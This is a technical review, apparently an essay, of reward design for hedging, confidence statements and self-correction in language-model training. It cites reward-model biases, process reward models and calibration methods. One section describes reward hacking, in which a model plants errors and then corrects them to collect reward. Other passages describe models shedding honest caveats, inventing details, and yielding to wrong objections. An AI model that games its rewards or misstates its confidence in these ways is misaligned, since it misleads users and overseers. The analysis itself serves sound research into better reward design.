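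Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it adds "I may be wrong" to all 100 answers, the reader learns nothing about which 20 to check. If it adds the caveat to only 30 answers, and 15 of those are wrong, then a hedged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 7%.

Rewarding every caveat would produce the model that hedges everything, and penalizing every caveat would remove the warning from those 15 wrong answers. A good reward has to raise the score of a wrong answer when the model hedges it, and lower the score of a right answer when the doubt is needless. The effect of "may" on the score therefore depends on the answer it qualifies, just as the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it, so no fixed score for "may" can produce this reward.

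Models' hedges currently carry only a little information. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets. Because a model might use "perhaps" differently from a person, the study measured each model's average confidence in the sentences where it used a given hedge. Confidence in a sentence was the share of the model's other sampled answers that did not contradict it.

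Within a dataset, a model's average confidence when using a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from treating "no hedge" as one of the options. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges therefore seems to indicate its confidence better than which hedge it chooses, so a system would have little basis for giving "perhaps" and "probably" different rewards.

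### Reward models score hedged answers too low

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how five reward models respond to doubt. Three were Skywork models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. The others were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa. The questions came from four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

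The researchers wrote each answer in two ways, either "The answer is X" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that an unbiased reward model that can do the task should rank the versions as follows:

right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

The actual scores broke this order in two places. The reward models usually scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. They also picked the right answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the right answer was hedged. The table shows both effects before and after a proposed repair. The last two columns cover MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

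| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer is hedged | Same, after repair | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Same, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 37.6% | 48.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 28.3% | 80.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 2.4% | 47.1% |

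It is fair to penalize a right answer somewhat for hedging, since needless doubt makes it less useful, but it should still score above a wrong one. On school mathematics problems, the top-ranked model, Skywork Llama 8B, scored the hedged right answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The bias against hedging had an exception on one set of trivia questions, where the Allen AI model scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 62.6% of the time.

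The penalty for hedging also hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly, almost as if the hedge had a fixed negative score. On MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the direct answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not.

The repair removes one direction from the reward model's internal activity. At the last token of a response, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over hedged answers and over direct answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then replace h with

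h − (p · h) p,

which leaves nothing along that direction. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The reward model calculates its score from the new list, with no retraining.

After the repair, Skywork Llama 8B favoured the direct version of the right answer on MMLU 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not, so its response to doubt had begun to depend on its ability to answer. Its average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. When the original and repaired models disagreed on that benchmark, GPT-5.1 judged that the responses chosen by the repaired models expressed more uncertainty. This shows that the repair carries over to other kinds of text, but not that the extra uncertainty was justified.

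Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In a second test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer to each question and noted which version the reward model scored highest. They measured how well this top-scoring label correlated with whether the model scored the right answer above the wrong ones. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork Llama 8B from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing them at half strength left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

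The test with labels follows *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which added random confidence scores from 0 to 10 to the responses in the first RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the response was bad. The paper also found that language models mostly rated their own confidence near the top of the scale after preference training, but spread their scores more widely before it.

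One of two remedies that Leng and colleagues propose is to train the reward model further on copies of good and bad responses that state high or low confidence, until it scores high confidence above low on good responses and below low on bad ones. In one test on school mathematics, this cut the language model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

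The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the response as q, and compares q with m, a running average of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

q + 2(q − m)(s − 0.5), which simplifies to m + 2s(q − m).

Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for an above-average response and lowers it for a below-average one. If the average score is 1, a response that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 at a confidence of 0.1. A response that scores 0 gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and +0.8 at 0.1. These four rewards follow the order that Fein and colleagues ask for. The weakness is that the method treats "better than average" as "right", so a correct but poorly written answer would get a higher reward by sounding unsure.

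### What dividing the score could add

All of these scores apply to whole responses, so the bias exists before any method divides a score among tokens. Suppose a reward model gives "The answer is Paris" 0.8 and the hedged version 0.3. If these are the only two samples, their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25 at every token. The changes to "Paris" roughly cancel, leaving pressure against the hedge. A response-level reward therefore trains the model to drop the hedge, but slowly and noisily.

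Scoring the response with and without the hedge assigns the difference of −0.5 directly to the hedge. Training on that difference would teach the same bias from fewer samples. It could also penalize the hedge in cases where a response-level reward would not. If the hedged answer scores 0.3 and all the other samples score 0.1, a response-level reward makes the hedge more likely, but training each token on its own reward still makes it less likely. The reward is divided accurately in both cases, since dropping the hedge would have raised the score, so the bias comes from the score itself.

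A biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident language model, though. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model. With ordinary training, the model's stated confidence stayed where it had started. The researchers then subtracted a small charge for every token:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

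With λ at 4 or 8, responses got shorter as intended, but the model also became more confident and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

The per-token penalty is the same for hedges as for any other text. Caveats may be among the first things a model drops because they use tokens and earn little from a reward model that gives expressions of doubt low scores. At λ = 4, a 12-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.48. Lamparth and colleagues warn that removing one bias from a reward can shift the pressure to another, and prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule this out. This could also happen with the correction for hedging, which Fein and colleagues tested on reward models without training a language model on the corrected scores.

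### A reward that counts hedge words

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward for image captions that includes an explicit penalty for hedging. A judge model compares the caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, checks each one against the image and notes any errors. A caption with as many errors as the reference, weighted by severity, gets 0.5, and one with fewer gets more. A program then counts hedges in the caption and multiplies the reward by

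exp(−0.1 × excess hedges).

Each caption can contain one hedge for every 90 words without penalty. One hedge beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, two by 0.819 and five by 0.607.

The program looks for four kinds of expression:

- words of doubt, such as "maybe", "probably", "seems" and "could be"
- approximations, such as "roughly", "about" and "some kind of"
- alternatives, such as "red or orange"
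- admissions of uncertainty, such as "hard to tell" and "not entirely sure".

The researchers reason that a captioning model can avoid errors by never making a definite claim. A caption that calls a red car "red or orange" is hard to mark as false, and a model that hedged every claim this way could earn a high reward for a useless description. The concern is reasonable, because in the same experiments, models trained on a single overall score learned to make fewer false claims partly by leaving out more of what the image showed.

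But the judge's instructions already include a better rule, which is to mark a hedge as an error when the image is clear and accept it when the image is ambiguous. The word count penalizes hedges regardless of the image, including those the judge accepts.

Suppose the image shows a ship in thick fog, and the model writes a 150-word caption that includes this sentence: "It is hard to tell how many people are on deck, perhaps a dozen, and the flag looks like the Dutch one." The sentence is accurate and contains three hedges. A caption of this length may contain one hedge without penalty, so two are in excess.

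A rival caption of the same length says that exactly 12 people are on deck. The judge finds ten differences between each caption and the error-free reference. It finds no errors in the careful caption and counts the rival's invented number as one severe error, which carries a penalty of 0.05.

| Caption | Reward before the penalty | Excess hedges | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 × 0.819 ≈ 0.41 |
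| Confident, one severe error | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The confident caption gets the higher reward. The careful one would score higher only if the confident one contained a second severe error, which would lower its reward to 0.40. Training would therefore favour inventing a number over admitting that the fog hides it.

A word list also catches words that are not hedges. As described, the pattern would match "around" in "people sitting around a table". It can also miss real hedges, and the paper acknowledges that a model could learn to hedge in ways the program doesn't detect. Penalizing only the hedges that the judge marks as unjustified would address the researchers' concern without punishing honest doubt, as long as the judge can tell when an image is unclear.

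### When a teacher knows the answer

Token-level training can also remove expressions of doubt without any rule about hedges. In self-distillation, one copy of a model acts as the teacher and another as the student, and only the teacher's prompt includes the correct solution. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards the teacher's. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher tends to give hedges less probability, so the student learns to express less doubt even though it doesn't have the solution.

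In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted ten words that signal doubt in responses to 100 difficult mathematics problems. The words included "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", which often begins a correction. A 7-billion-parameter model used 182.5 of these words per response without the solution and 8.8 with the solution in its prompt. Responses were also much shorter with the solution, but length explains only part of the drop, since the rate fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

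Self-distillation from a teacher that had the full solution cut the model's score on the AIME24 competition problems by about 40%. GRPO, which used only the correctness of the final answer, raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0% and led the model to express doubt slightly more.

To test whether the loss of doubt was a cause of the lower scores, Kim and colleagues penalized it directly. They ran GRPO as usual, but at each of the ten words they replaced the advantage A with

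min(A, −0.5).

Hedge words received a fixed negative reward, applied token by token, so they became less likely even in responses that reached the right answer. Responses got shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the doubts that remained were better placed.

Shorter reasoning could account for some of the damage. An earlier paper by most of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), changed the style more directly. They told models to reason without expressing doubt, kept 800 responses with correct answers, and trained the same models on them. Accuracy still fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another.

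Not all of the doubt was useful. In chemistry, where the questions came in only six main types, self-distillation shortened the responses and improved the results. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt is largely redundant on familiar, repetitive tasks and becomes more valuable as problems get more varied. GRPO also reduced expressions of doubt in Qwen3-8B, which had initially used more of them, and the model's scores stayed about the same. Some of this doubt was apparently filler, and GRPO removed it with a reward based only on correct answers, without a list of doubt words.

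These experiments concern doubt expressed in a model's reasoning, not caveats addressed to a user. Training may affect the two differently, because doubt during reasoning can lead the model to a better answer, while a caveat after the answer can only tell the reader how far to trust it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An alternative to scoring hedge words is to have the model state its confidence as a number and reward it for being accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula used by one such method, RLCR:

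reward = z − (c − z)².

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 |

The order is again the one an unbiased reward model should give. The reward is at most zero for a wrong answer and at least zero for a right one, so a model gains nothing by giving wrong answers with low confidence. A model also gets more reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 0.6 and only about 0.24 when it states 0.95.

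Rewarding only correct answers provides no such incentive. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO with a reward for right answers raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and increased its overconfidence. RLCR reduced overconfidence but also lowered accuracy somewhat. The paper proves that, for an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy works against the change that most improves calibration.

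DCPO gives different tokens different rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The reward for correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration only to the confidence tokens. If the model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1, training can discourage the answer and encourage the low confidence, whereas a single reward would push both in the same direction.

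On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. Calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128. Dividing the reward helps here because each part of the response has a distinct function and its own standard of success, so there is no need to assign a value to individual words such as "perhaps".

Training models to state their confidence as a number has its own problems. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO mostly stated the same few confidence values whether their answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes, so a model that never states 0.4 gets no chance to learn when 0.4 is right. The paper's method, CREDO, takes the confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens and trains it directly, so training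 doesn't depend on which numbers the model writes. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps stated confidence but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

All these methods need answers that can be checked by a program or against a reference solution, and most everyday advice has no such answers. They also cover only one kind of useful caveat, statements of doubt. A confidence of 0.9 can express doubt about whether ibuprofen is safe, but it can't convey that the danger comes from taking it with blood thinners. To reward that caveat, a judge would have to check the exception, much as the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* checks each claim against the image.

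## Corrections: an error followed by its repair

A correction comes after the error, when a left-to-right method has already scored it, and often repeats the error to retract it. Suppose a model writes, "17 times 6 is 112. Sorry, I said 112, but it is 102." The first "112" is a mistake, while the second is part of a true statement about the mistake. A good per-token reward would penalize the first, spare the second and reward "102". A fixed list of word scores can't do this because it gives both instances of "112" the same score.

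The closest measurements come from process reward models, mostly in mathematics. These models score one step at a time, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, so the whole retraction, including the repeated "112", gets a single score. This is easier than scoring each token. If they score corrections wrongly, per-token rewards are probably wrong too, but success at scoring steps may not carry over to tokens.

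### Labels that stop at the first error

A process reward model learns from solutions in which someone has marked the steps as correct or wrong. Take this solution to a problem about two boxes of pencils:

1. Each box holds 17 rows of 6 pencils, so I need 17 times 6.
2. 17 times 6 is 112.
3. So two boxes hold 224.
4. No, that's wrong: 17 times 6 is 102.
5. So two boxes hold 204.

Step 2 is plainly wrong. Step 3 is harder to label, because doubling 112 gives 224, but the result is false. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that a step's correctness may become ambiguous after the first error. Many datasets record only where the first error occurs, which avoids the question.

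Gadetsky and colleagues train their model to predict that position. The score for a first error at step j is

log P(j) = log P(step j is wrong) + the sum of log P(step t is correct) over all t < j.

The formula omits every step after the first error, so those steps have no effect on training. In the pencil example, the model would learn only from steps 1 and 2.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness for everything written so far instead of for single steps. Once a solution contains an error, every continuation of it also counts as wrong, on the grounds that later steps inherit the error. This definition also makes it possible to train on final answers alone. If an answer is wrong, there must be an error somewhere, and the model learns to find it by comparing many solutions.

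In one example, a solution multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The model's estimated probability of an error jumps from 0.07 to 0.99 at that step and stays there to the end, as it should for a solution that never recovers. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error, the method reached an average F1 score of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method trained on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

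There is a good practical reason to use labels of this kind. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, point out that the first error has a definite location, while nobody can say what a step's true score should be. They therefore use a process reward model only to find the first error in responses with wrong final answers. Training then gives extra credit to the steps before the error and penalizes what follows.

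Those earlier steps are often worth keeping. Of 3,000 failed responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but found the right answer at least once when restarted from the correct opening of a failed attempt. On several mathematics benchmarks, the method also beat training on final answers alone.

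But the method handles corrections badly, whether or not the response succeeds. Suppose a response makes an error at step 4, repairs it at step 5 and makes a fatal error at step 9. Everything from step 4 onwards, including the repair, gets the same penalty. If the response instead avoids the error at step 9 and reaches the right answer, the method doesn't check for errors, so the mistake at step 4 gets as much credit as its repair.

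### Solutions that recover

Stopping at the first error made sense when language models seldom corrected themselves. Newer reasoning models often do, and Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested whether process reward models could handle such corrections. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one in which every step was correct and one containing errors that were later repaired. The table shows how often three 7-billion-parameter models judged the solutions to be correct.

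| Process reward model | No errors | Errors later repaired | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Skywork | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| MathShepherd | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Some of the drop may occur because the solutions with mistakes come from harder problems. A model designed to count any solution with an error as wrong would also fail on the repaired set. Even so, a developer who used the MathShepherd model to choose among solutions would reject most of the repaired ones.

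Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling the steps after an error. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong too. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. In the pencil example, step 3 is wrong because it doubles 112, while steps 4 and 5 are correct.

OpenAI's o1 applied the rules to the training solutions. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of its labels in a sample, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's, so applying the rules evidently requires a capable model. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million samples. Its F1 score for single steps was 0.828, against 0.768 for the best existing model.

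That existing model, from the Qwen family, marked 97% of the correct steps as correct, but only 63% of the steps it marked correct were. MathShepherd rejected more than 60% of the correct steps. The new model was more balanced than the Qwen model, scoring 81% and 85% on the same two measures. The comparison somewhat favours the new model because o1 also helped label the test set.

Another experiment tested whether the labels after the first error improved accuracy. The researchers trained a second model on the same solutions but discarded everything after the first error. When each model chose the best of 64 solutions, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 79.2% with the later labels and 78.0% without them. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, the scores correspond to seven correct answers out of 30 with the later labels and six without them.

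The researchers then trained the model without later labels on extra solutions to make up for the missing labels. It matched the other model on MATH500 and solved five of the competition problems. Labels after the first error therefore provide more training data per solution, but the evidence that a model learns something from them that it can't learn from earlier labels rests on a couple of competition problems. The experiment also tested how the models chose between solutions, so it doesn't show how well either model judged the repairs.

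### Credit for a mistake that gets fixed

Labels based on final answers can have the opposite fault and treat a repaired error as correct. To label a step without human help, developers often let a language model continue from it several times and check the answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A hard label counts the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches it.

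Suppose the model continues eight times from "17 times 6 is 112", and in five cases it corrects the mistake and finishes with 204. The soft label is 5/8 and the hard label is "correct", although the step is false. The label also depends on which model writes the continuations. When Yang and colleagues used two models to label the same 1,000 solutions this way, the labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and they matched less often on longer solutions.

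Xie and colleagues remove the undeserved credit by using a second language model as a judge. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, the judge checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the example, all five successes depended on retracting "112", so both labels fall to zero.

The researchers compared the results with human labels, using seven models to write the continuations. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the F1 score of the hard labels rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points. The largest gain was from 0.521 to 0.685. A process reward model trained on the corrected labels averaged 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the original labels. The score rose to 57.4 after a further stage in which the model revised labels that differed strongly from its predictions.

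The next table applies each rule to the pencil solution. The outcome columns use hard labels. They assume that some continuations from every step succeed, but that those from steps 2 and 3 succeed only if they explicitly correct those steps.

| Step | First error only | Wrong once it contains an error | Propagation and cessation | Final outcome | Outcome, with repairs discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
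| 1. Sets up 17 times 6 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Gets 112 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 3. Doubles it to 224 | No label | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 4. Corrects it to 102 | No label | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5. Doubles it to 204 | No label | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The disagreement is partly about what a label is for. Xie and colleagues hold that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't depend on what the model would write next. Credit, as Zhang's survey uses the term, does depend on what comes next, so a slip that the model almost always catches deserves only a small penalty, which soft labels can express. Hard labels are too generous on either view, because they treat a step the model recovers from by luck once in eight attempts the same as one it recovers from every time.

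Jia and colleagues suggest keeping their stricter definition but still crediting repairs, by scoring only what remains after the solution has withdrawn its mistakes. They represent a solution as a network of statements, with arrows from each statement to the conclusions drawn from it. Step 4 would replace "112", and the "224" that depends on it, with "102". The resulting fall in the estimated probability of an error would measure the value of the repair.

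The proposal is conceptual, and it depends on knowing what each retraction withdraws. Like any negator, "No, that's wrong" has a scope, but its scope lies in earlier sentences. In the pencil solution, the phrase directly follows "224", but the mistake it corrects is one step earlier.

### What a model can gain by being wrong first

A model can learn the wrong habit even from perfect labels if the training algorithm treats rewards and penalties differently. Suppose a per-token reward gives −1 for an error, +1 for its repair and 0 for everything else. The table compares the totals when rewards and penalties both count, when the algorithm clips penalties to zero, and when it ignores rewards. The last row assumes that the scorer wrongly penalizes the repeated "112" in "I said 112, but it is 102".

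| Response | Both count | Penalties clipped to zero | Only penalties count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right the first time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error, no repair | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Error, then repair | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Error, then a repair that repeats it | −1 | +1 | −2 |

When an error and its repair both count, their scores cancel out. When the algorithm clips penalties, making a mistake and fixing it earns +1, more than getting the answer right the first time. A model could collect this reward repeatedly by deliberately making small errors and correcting them.

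When only penalties count, a repair earns no reward and risks a second penalty if it repeats the error. Leaving the error uncorrected is therefore safer. The advantage is even greater if the scorer detects an error only when the response acknowledges it, because the response then loses a point only for acknowledged errors.

Rewarding the final answer solves only part of the problem. Suppose a right final answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores 0. If only penalties count among the per-token rewards, a plain repair scores +1 in total and leaving the error uncorrected scores −1, so the model has a reason to correct itself. But if the algorithm clips penalties, a repaired error scores 3 and a right first attempt scores 2, so the model still gets a higher score by making an error on purpose and then correcting it.

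Researchers have built rewards that resemble both lopsided columns. *M3-AD* (2026), which trains models to spot defects in photographs of industrial products, gives a bonus when the model reconsiders a wrong judgment and corrects it. Changing a right judgment to a wrong one brings a penalty larger than the bonus, and reconsidering without any improvement brings a small one. These penalties discourage needless reconsideration, but a model that is right at once and doesn't reconsider gets zero from this part of the reward. Unless another part rewards the first judgment, that model scores lower than one that is wrong and then corrects itself.

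Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a reward that is never positive. Their model estimates h, the probability that a step puts the solution beyond recovery when the earlier steps have not. The reward for the step is

r = log(1 − h).

A step with h = 0.5 gets a reward of about −0.69. A perfect repair has h = 0 and gets 0, so the earlier penalty remains. Phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became more common during training, and accuracy rose with them, although one might expect a model trained this way to stop correcting itself. Under two other kinds of step reward, such phrases hardly increased.

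The reward design is a likely explanation, because the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the final answer is right, so leaving an error in place should earn less total reward than fixing it. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers counted phrases rather than successful corrections. The models trained with the other rewards had also lapsed into long, repetitive text, which could explain why they reflected so little.

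### Paying for repairs without paying for errors

One way to remove the incentive to plant errors is to have the model correct errors that are already in its prompt. *ScRPO* (2025) stores a model's wrong solutions and later puts them in the prompt, instructing the model to reflect on what went wrong. It applies the reward for a right final answer only to the text of the correction. The model can't gain by writing a worse first attempt at this stage, because that attempt is already written.

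*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the model answer twice and gives each attempt only its own reward, so a successful second attempt doesn't raise the reward for a bad first one. When the researchers let the first attempt share in the later reward, with a discount of 0.8 and an extra reward meant to encourage improvement, the model fell back into not correcting itself. The argument that early mistakes cancel favours counting later rewards in full, but it concerns which behaviour is best and can't guarantee that training will find it.

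A reward for corrections also has to avoid encouraging false ones, such as "17 times 6 is 102. No, that's wrong. It is 112." The first principle in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) is that a reflection must neither invent errors in correct steps nor approve wrong ones. Models often fail at this when someone disputes their answer. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) challenged two models' answers with objections from other models. When the original answer was wrong and the objection right, Qwen3-8B ended with the correct answer 84.1% of the time. When the original answer was right and the objection wrong, it ended with the correct answer only 53.3% of the time. For Gemma-2 9B the figures were 93.2% and 25.1%. The models apparently gave in to most objections, right or wrong.

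Abbasloo and Cheng train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on the objection and then answer again. The reward has four main parts:

- 1 for a right first answer
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong
- 0.4 for a correct ruling on the objection
- −0.5 for abandoning a right answer or for staying wrong when the objection was right.

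| First answer | Objection | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rejects the objection and keeps its answer | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Accepts the objection and ends up wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Accepts the objection and ends up right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects the objection and stays wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Rejects the objection and finds the right answer | 2.4 |

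A model that starts with a wrong answer can earn as much reward as one that is right throughout, but never more. This depends on the point given for a correct first answer. Without that point, a model that kept a right answer would get 1.4, while one that recovered from two wrong answers would still get 2.4.

Abbasloo and Cheng deliberately penalize giving in and stubbornness equally. If only giving in were penalized, the model would hold on to its answers but lose the ability to revise them. They also object to rewarding the final answer alone, because a model that drops a right answer and then recovers it gets the same reward as one that kept it throughout. In their experiments, training for accuracy alone made this dropping and recovering more common. Compared with more ordinary training, their method reduced the share of right answers that models gave up under challenge by an average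 of 25.3 points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma.

These rewards apply to whole answers. To use them on a correction in the middle of a response, a system would have to find where the first attempt ends and the repair begins.

### Credit for the correcting word

A method that scores the complete response can at least give the repair more weight than the words around it. Hu and colleagues show this with DATC, which uses gradients to decide how strongly to train each token. In one example, a user asked what legacies the "Greek Empire" had left, and the response began, "The Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece". The response had an advantage of +1.47, and DATC gave "accurately" a very high weight. The main experiments cap weights at 4, so a token in this response could have an advantage of up to 5.88.

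Encouragingly, the method credited a word that introduces a correction. But the researchers chose this excerpt as one of four illustrations, and "accurately" is a favourable word even on its own, so a cruder scorer might also have credited it. A retraction such as "No, that's wrong" would be a harder test, because a scorer would have to reward words that usually signal failure.

DATC's weights are always positive, so training also reinforces "The Greek Empire". That is less of a problem than reinforcing "112", because the user introduced the phrase and the response needed to repeat it.
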